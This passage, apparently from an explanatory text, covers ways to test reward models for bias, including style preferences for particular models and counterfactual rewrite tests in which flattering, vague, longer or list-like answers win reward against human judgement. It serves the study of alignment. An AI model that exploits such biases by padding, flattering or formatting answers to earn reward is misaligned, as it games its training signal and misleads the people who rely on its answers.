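Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model contradicted the human label on 26% of pairs. On pairs where it contradicted the label both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 34% of the time. Low agreement with raters can therefore indicate poor labels, and high agreement can indicate shared bias.

Synthetic labels also need a check for bias related to the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* measured how typical each answer was of particular models and compared this with the answer's reward. All the reward models tested showed weak but statistically significant preferences for or against some models' styles. A developer who draws training and test answers from the same model could miss such a preference.

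The most direct test changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest as similar as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like. They then had the results rewritten to remove the added feature, so that both versions in each comparison were rewrites. The reward models' choices differed from the majority choice of three human judges 39.4% of the time on average. Further training on pairs in which the answer with the added feature was rejected reduced this to 32.5%. The average RewardBench score hardly changed, so a developer relying on that benchmark would not have noticed the problem.

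Like held-out accuracy, comparing a reward model with human judgments can miss a bias that people share. The reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time but conflicted with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked lists about as much. Designers who think lists deserve no extra reward have to judge the bias by the 89.5% preference rate.

For most features, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgement, so three judgements on each of 100 pairs cost $300. The same money would buy about 230 more training labels at $1.30 each. Measuring how often the reward model prefers the altered version requires no human judgements, so a developer can test thousands of pairs for little more than the cost of rewriting them.
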